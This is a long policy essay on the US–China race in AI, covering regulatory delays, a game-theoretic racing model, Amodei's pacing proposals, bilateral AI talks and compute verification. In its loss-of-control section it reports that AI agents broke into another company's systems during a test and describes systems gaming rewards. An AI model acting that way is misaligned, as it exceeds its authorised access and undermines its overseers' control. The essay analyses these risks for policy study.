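In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects other countries to stay close behind the United States. But he thinks a shortage of computing power will limit how much they can do with the models they obtain.

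A short lead would also be worth more if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress could take only a decade. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the ordinary pace. Abiri's figures come from a slower period and can't rule this out. But new weapons would still have to go through testing, procurement and production, and a spy who stole the leading model could erase much of the advantage in a day.

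### Do safety rules cost much time?

Companies and politicians who favour acceleration often say that even modest rules would hand China the lead. Abiri replies that well-designed rules can help innovation, and takes most of his examples from other industries.

California's zero-emission vehicle mandate is a poor guide to AI safety rules. It required carmakers to sell such vehicles, which gave companies a reason to build a new product and helped create a market for electric cars, including Tesla's. A rule that models must pass a test before release creates no new customers.

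Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs a "regulatory sandbox" in which selected firms try out new financial products under supervision. These firms received authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual and later attracted more investment. But the selected firms may have been stronger to begin with, and the comparison is with ordinary regulation rather than no regulation.

American drug regulation shows that money can make a regulator faster. The Food and Drug Administration took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before a 1992 law let it charge companies fees, and it now takes about 9.9. But even a review of that length would use up the whole American lead in AI.

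Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. He cites a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors said clear regulation was the main thing that would help a market grow, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He also cites IBM's report that common standards cut the time it needed to approve outside data by 58 per cent, but IBM was describing its own record-keeping, which is much simpler than checking whether a model is dangerous.

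The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri draws on, attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, and less to its digital rules. If the same is true of the United States, threatening foreign students' visas could slow American AI more than requiring companies to test their models.

Abiri points out that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months in 2023 while they assessed it. Rules can therefore cause serious delays, since six months is about as long as the whole gap between the United States and China in AI. Later Chinese models were approved within weeks once the government had standardised the paperwork, so the United States would benefit from setting up and practising its reviews before it urgently needs them.

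How much a rule slows development also depends on its design. Suppose a company releases four models a year and each one needs six weeks of outside testing. If its researchers can work on the next model during the tests, each model reaches customers six weeks late, but the delays don't add up. If all work has to stop during each test, the company loses 24 weeks a year. Abiri shows that some rules would slow development only a little, but he doesn't show that this is true of strict ones.

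### How racing affects safety

A country that leads in developing a technology can still be harmed by it. Abiri lists dangers that deregulation could make worse, including disinformation and cyberattacks. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down American share prices. Rules requiring companies to label AI-generated images would help against amateurs, but foreign intelligence services could use models that don't add labels.

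He has a better case on biological weapons. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether a person or an AI model designed them. Some firms would do so voluntarily, but an attacker needs only one that doesn't, so screening works much better as a legal requirement. Developers can also restrict access to models they run themselves, but they can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and the Action Plan supports open-weight models.

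Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple mathematical model to explain why developers who all want to avoid a disaster may still risk one. It works like this:

1. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum called *µ*. A higher *µ* means that differences in ability matter more.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
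3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works properly. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster for everyone.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, *e*. With enmity of 0, it does not care who wins. With enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

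Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both have chosen the same safety level, *s*. If one team lowers its level by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* to it. But a disaster also becomes one point more likely if it wins, which happens half the time. Each team therefore has reason to cut safety until *s* falls to one half. Both stop there, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time and so has less to lose from lowering its own safety level, and safety falls to one fifth.

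The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the danger rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much they know about their own and each other's abilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Larger differences in ability, represented by a higher *µ*, reduce the danger. If *µ* were 2, two bitter rivals with no information would take no risks, because cutting corners would gain them so little.

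The model partly supports Aschenbrenner. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A wider lead therefore allows more care. But a policy that widens the lead may also increase enmity. If a lead of 0.2 with enmity of 0.5 becomes a lead of 0.3 with enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.3. A government that keeps telling its companies that a Chinese success would be a catastrophe could raise enmity enough to lose more safety than it gains from the extra speed.

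In the model, the lead that matters is also the one over the nearest competitor, whatever its nationality. The United States could be years ahead of China while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were only weeks apart and still had strong reasons to hurry.

Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single finishing line and treats every precaution as a loss of speed, although customers may prefer a reliable AI system. But companies seem to behave roughly as it predicts. Brundage wrote in 2025 that outside testers typically got a few days or weeks with a new AI model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepted that better testing methods explained part of the change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said in their safety policies at the time that they might relax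 their safeguards if others did.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI would expose the United States to three dangers. The country could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether.

A country that speeds up development could still lose the race, because at most one can come first. Racing could also lead to war, a danger Wright saw in export controls too, because a rival might attack before Organski's stronger side had secured its advantage. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this would happen: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. They worry more about a crisis over Taiwan in which each government misjudges the other's AI or relies on automated advice with too little time to question it.

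The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even very advanced AI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off computer networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the real strike. If Fearon is right, China has less reason to start a war over AI, but the United States also has less to fear from coming second. If he is wrong, an AI lead is worth much more, but the danger of war is also much greater. It is therefore hard to argue both that an AI lead would be decisive and that pursuing one is safe.

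Sarah Kreps argues the opposite, that faster progress could steady relations. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments know something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period would leave less time for uncertainty to cause mistakes. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to work out how a blockade or sanctions might look to the other side.

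Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, because she assumes that governments can see published test results, estimates of each other's computing power and similar signs of progress. But Rendall and colleagues point out that racing tends to make companies and governments more secretive, and Kreps accepts that a country that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it. Open-weight models help only a little, since they show only what a company has released. Faster development without openness could leave governments just as uncertain, with less time to ask questions.

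Kreps also seems to disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about information, because they describe different risks. Knowing a rival's capabilities may prevent an accidental war, but a developer that learns its rival is close may be tempted to skip a test. To reduce both risks, a government has to limit corner-cutting as well as share information.

Unlike the other two dangers, loss of control would also harm the winner. Developers train AI systems with rewards, and the systems sometimes earn them in ways nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers during a cybersecurity test, which Rendall and colleagues cite as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. A system far more capable than people might be impossible to stop. People disagree about how likely this is, but a race leaves less time to find out and makes it harder to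 work with the rival on safety research.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed intolerable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing cut the chance of subjection to China by 20 percentage points and raised the chance of losing control of AI by 2 points. Racing would be worthwhile only if losing control were less than ten times as bad as subjection. Someone who thinks loss of control could mean human extinction will probably decide against racing on those terms. Those who think loss of control is almost impossible will reject the 2-point estimate as too high.

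### When would the care begin?

Aschenbrenner's argument requires the United States to stop at some point and give up some of its lead for the sake of caution, but nobody has said when. The officials and experts Qian asked had no particular size of lead in mind, and the Action Plan doesn't specify one at which caution would take priority. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present administration would give up any lead for caution. They note that mass dismissals of recently hired federal workers in early 2025 threatened most of the government's AI staff, including people working on safety.

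Events since 2024 have matched Aschenbrenner's essay better on speed than on caution. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks the essay's forecasts that came with dates and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The strong government response Aschenbrenner expected has mostly not happened, though his prediction of a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 could still come true.

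Even if the United States did stop, the time it gained might do little to reduce the harms that worry Bellafiore. Aschenbrenner wanted to use the lead to make superintelligence safe, but unemployment, lost skills and surveillance would come earlier, while the country was still rushing to build it.

Speed can make these harms worse, even if the technology is the same. Suppose that an occupation has a million workers, that 50,000 leave it each year to retire or change careers, and that AI will eliminate 200,000 of the jobs. If this takes ten years, 20,000 jobs disappear each year, and employers can avoid dismissals by leaving some vacancies unfilled. If it takes two years, 100,000 jobs disappear each year but only 50,000 workers leave, so employers dismiss the other 50,000 each year, or 100,000 in all. The slower pace would also give the Action Plan's retraining programmes ten years to work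 instead of two.

Faster development also leaves legislatures less time to respond, and some of its supporters want to restrict them further. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was necessary to beat China. The ban did not become law. It would have removed a possible source of protection for more than 13 times as long as the highest current estimate of the American lead.

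Some kinds of faster development make the country more capable without giving the police a new power over anyone, such as connecting a power station to the grid sooner or using AI to find flaws in a hospital's software before criminals do. The harm at home grows when a government rushes to use AI on its own citizens. The abuses of the Cold War took a long time to correct, so a lead of a few months leaves very little time to undo a mistake.

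## Can a state rule out some uses, or agree limits with its rival?

A country could keep AI and still limit its use in two ways, which Altman's claim that "there is no third option" overlooks. It could forbid its own government certain uses (selective adoption), or it could agree with its rival that neither will do certain things. Selective adoption needs nobody else's consent, but it leaves the rival free to do whatever the country has refused to do. An agreement would restrain both countries, provided each can tell whether the other is keeping it.

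### Amodei's exception

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries."

He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but puts democratic governments second on his list of possible abusers. A dictator today needs police and soldiers to carry out his orders, and some of them will refuse. AI needs very few people to run it, so a government that turned it against its own citizens would meet fewer refusals. The essay applies the rule to four technologies.

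| Technology | What Amodei fears | Use he accepts | His line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance at home | A complete list of everyone who disagrees with the government | None | Firm |
| Mass propaganda | AI agents that study people for years and reshape their opinions | None | Firm |
| Fully autonomous weapons | A drone army that a handful of people could command | Defending countries such as Ukraine and Taiwan | Softer, with great caution and safeguards |
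| AI for strategic decisions | Expert plans for seizing power | Advising democracies on their defence | Softer, with scrutiny and safeguards |

Amodei doesn't think existing law is enough to enforce the firm lines. The US Constitution probably allows the government to record every conversation on a public street, for example. Until recently nobody could have listened to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out who is loyal. He supports new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He also wants an international taboo, under which the worst uses would count as crimes against humanity.

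The rule would not prevent the harms Bellafiore fears that have nothing to do with resembling China, such as mass unemployment.

### Can a government keep the uses apart?

Jervis's second variable was whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Selective adoption raises a similar but easier question about permitted and forbidden uses of AI. Only the country's own judges and legislators, not a foreign rival, have to be able to tell the two apart, and they can demand records that no foreign inspector would see.

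Inspecting the software alone won't reveal much about how an agency uses it, because a model that summarises intercepted Russian messages can summarise American ones equally well. The only differences are whose messages it reads and on what authority. A workable rule would therefore have to cover data and access to it. It might require a warrant before an agency searches citizens' records, and a log of every search, which a court can read and the agency cannot edit. This would fail if the agency ran a secret programme that bypassed the log. American agencies ran secret surveillance programmes during the Cold War.

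Foreign uses are a weak point in Amodei's version. He would let democracies use AI in their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". But a system that can persuade millions of people in China could also persuade Americans. Once an agency owns such a system, the ban on using it at home depends on the agency's restraint and on the people who supervise it. A stricter rule would forbid the agency to build the system, but the country would then lose the foreign use too.

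How much a rival gains from a country's restraint varies greatly among the four technologies. China gains almost nothing if the United States declines to watch or indoctrinate its own people. Mass surveillance might catch some foreign spies, but police can also pursue them with warrants. But a country that refused to build autonomous weapons could lose battles. If an enemy jams the radio links, a drone that needs a human pilot stops working, while one that chooses its own targets keeps flying.

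Amodei therefore sets firm limits on uses that a democracy can give up without losing much, and softer limits on those it might badly need. That is sensible, but on weapons he asks for caution without saying what a democracy should do if its rival shows none. Some safeguards would do little to weaken a country in a war abroad. A ban on flying armed autonomous drones over American cities, for instance, would make a coup harder without affecting the defence of Taiwan.

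Amodei also has a commercial interest. His company sells AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and his rule permits most of what they might want to buy. The chip controls he supports would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He lists AI companies among the dangers, and concedes that this is awkward for the head of one. Some of his positions have cost Anthropic money. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, as Chhabra told the Senate, and it kept two exceptions in its dispute with the Pentagon. His commercial interest is more reason to question how much AI he thinks democracies need than to question which uses he would forbid.

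### Slowing down at home

A country could also restrain itself by limiting how fast its companies develop AI, whatever the use. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published the second part of his plan for this, which he calls pacing the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe its five proposed rules:

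1. Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's.
4. A company that finished a much stronger model would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.
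5. The government could stop a company from training or running a model whose abilities had passed set limits if its safeguards had not improved to match.

Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also plans to try out a waiting period of only 14 days.

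The plan does not depend on China slowing down. It would keep export controls, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and protect American models from theft and distillation. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He told ChinaTalk in an earlier interview that if the two countries were evenly matched, both would have every reason to keep going, because the technology has so much economic and military value. His September essay, though, includes a later step in which democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, according to The Indian Express.

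The waiting period would use up some of the American lead, and invented numbers can illustrate how much. If a new model lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast, a company that has to wait spends 90 days on work it could have done in 60, so it loses 30 days. If the model makes them three times as fast, the company loses 60 days. With two such models a year, it would lose two months at the lower speed and four at the higher, out of a lead of perhaps three to nine months. Companies would lose the most time when AI is speeding up research most, which is also when an undetected fault could do the most harm by passing into the next model.

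Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that typical safety rules would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training. That would reduce America's compute advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times. The estimate is reassuring about tests and paperwork, but a compulsory wait would cause delay as well as expense.

Critics have attacked the plan from both directions. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, thinks slowing down is not enough, and has proposed a bill with Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, a term for an industry, or some of its companies, shaping rules for its own benefit.

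Sacks has a point about the parts that concern China, because they would help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors. Embedded evaluators would also be harder for a company with a small staff to accommodate than for Anthropic. But The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June 2026 proposals would exempt small developers. The rules would cover only companies that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The November plan also lets states pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. An industry writing rules to suit itself would probably try to block stricter state laws and shield companies that follow the rules from liability.

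The White House prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September six AI companies signed its one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor their models and accept outside checks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company breaking its word could put the public at risk.

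A binding law would probably need enough votes to override a presidential veto, which takes 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts the Democrats at no fewer than 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November elections. Up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would therefore have to join every Democrat. Wiblin expects stronger export controls to win bipartisan support much more easily, so Congress might pass the half of Amodei's plan that restrains China without the half that restrains American companies.

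### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Chinese and American officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people must always control nuclear weapons. Xi and Donald Trump revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, where they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history.

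The two governments went a little further in Washington in September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the same terms in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

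Neither Trump nor Xi promised any limits. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he and China both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping it under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump afterwards ruled out "putting on brakes", said the US led by a year or more, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

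On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he saw the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. But VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

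Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent announced on television that they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement after the talks. Trump told reporters that minimal safeguards were good but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

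The understanding requires very little because it does not define its terms. An officer would count as "involved" whether they spent an hour on each computer-chosen target or approved 500 of them with one click. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The dialogue has also been slow to take shape. Officials had set the next round for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

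Neither country signed a wider agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

The incident channel is modest, but it could prevent a serious mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another American company without anyone ordering them to. If a similar accident disabled hospitals in Shanghai, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked them. A call from Washington might help, although it would be hard to prove that the damage was accidental, and Chinese officials might not answer. China's defence minister declined a call from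 his American counterpart after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

### Would China cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against going any further. Michaela Dodge studies security policy at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think China favours AI arms control for two reasons.

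One reason China might agree to limits is that it intends to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't have to. Dodge and Hochberg compare this with Germany's secret rearmament after the First World War and the Soviet Union's record on arms treaties. The other reason is that China is behind, so it would benefit from any rule that slowed the leader.

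They also think inspectors can't check AI as they check missiles. The same model can draft a legal document and then a fraudulent email, without any change an inspector could find. In their view, the United States should deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people, and go as fast as it can.

Arms control between enemies can work for a time if each can detect the other's cheating. China has an incentive to cheat, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly a promise can fail when nobody checks it. Agreements that gave inspectors access have a better record. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors into each other's bases and destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Russia later broke that treaty too, but the United States detected the new missile and withdrew.

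Their claim that nobody can inspect or cap computing power is also in tension with their alternative, which requires the United States to control chips already in use around the world. A government that can trace chips well enough to keep them from China has some of what it would need to count them under a treaty. It would still lack access to chips inside China, including Chinese-made ones.

The Tsinghua University scholars defend a different kind of agreement from the one Dodge and Hochberg attack. Xiao Qian worries that as AI systems become harder to understand, a government may mistake a malfunction for an attack. Xiao wants better channels for reporting incidents, joint discussions of safety testing, and more meetings between experts. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of such meetings since 2019. Sun Chenghao accepts that verification and distrust are serious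 obstacles on military matters, and thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Sun would start by asking Britain, France and Russia to join the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons.

None of this would slow Chinese AI down, so Beijing would have little to cheat on. It would also do little to end the competition. Xiao asks Washington, but not Beijing, to change its outlook. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal. Gao would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. At the same forum Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called for compulsory incident reports and said the two countries first need a common definition of an AI accident.

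### What inspectors could check

Verification, the means by which each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement, is much easier for some promises than for others.

| Promise | What a government would need to know | Could it check today? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of accidents | Little, since a warning helps the sender avoid retaliation | Mostly unnecessary |
| Limit the size of data centres | Where they are and how many chips they hold | Partly |
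| Limit how much compute goes into training a model | What the chips are doing | Not reliably |
| Test models before release | Which tests a company ran, and on which model | Only with access to the company |
| Keep people in charge of weapons | How military software and commanders behave in battle | No |

Data centres are the best place to start. The cooling equipment and power lines of the largest are visible from space, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Once a country had declared its chips, inspectors would need to check only a sample. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and is secretly using one in a hundred for forbidden work. If inspectors could tell what a chip had been doing, a random check of 300 would find at least one misused chip about 95 per cent of the time, because the chance that none of the 300 had been misused is 0.99^300, or about 5 per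 cent.

This would not find chips the country never declared. If a fifth of China's compute comes from smuggled chips, as one estimate suggests, even the United States does not know where much of it is.

Working out what a chip has been used for is harder. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the data and settings it used, and the inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of the training. If their results matched the snapshots, the record was probably accurate. To protect commercial secrets, the inspectors' computers could sit in a sealed facility that reported only whether the developer had kept the rules.

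*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) identifies six approaches that governments could combine, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. Some use security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. But some of the technology does not exist yet, and nobody has tested the whole system against a determined government. Dodge and Hochberg are therefore roughly right about what inspectors can do now, but too confident that this cannot change.

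Even a perfect count of chips would leave gaps. Developers keep finding ways to train models with less compute. If the amount they needed halved every year, a limit set in 2026 would allow models in 2028 that would have required four times as much compute when the limit was set. A stolen model could run on a small number of hidden chips. Counting chips also would not show whether the police were using permitted ones to watch dissidents.

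In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification now, although they are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm. They also favour a longer American lead, partly to gain bargaining power. Their case for verification is strong even for someone who distrusts China, because the research costs little compared with a data centre and commits nobody to a treaty. Without it, a president who decided during a crisis that both countries should stop would have no way to know whether China had stopped.

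### Mirror bacteria

In biotechnology, Chinese and Western scientists recently agreed to hold back on mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one. Cells build proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the reversed molecules.

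In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in the journal Science and called on researchers not to build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread among people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought that building one would take at least a decade and a great deal of money.

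Some of the 38 had hoped to make mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, stopped working towards one. The group also included scientists from institutes in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Tianjin. They did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror molecules, which could become useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

The appeal has no legal force. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025, but that isn't binding either. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans countries from making mirror bacteria as weapons, though no treaty bans research on them. Scientists still disagree about how early that research should stop. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make mirror medicines much cheaper to produce, but it would also be a big step towards a mirror cell.

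Restraint is unusually attractive in the case of mirror bacteria. In the terms of the earlier example, *c* is very large for every country, including the one that makes the bacterium, and *g* is close to zero. Each country does best to abstain whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other much. Scientists could also name the dangerous product before it existed, without restricting the useful research around it. AI developers have no equally clear place to stop, and each stronger model brings in money before anyone knows whether the next one will be dangerous.
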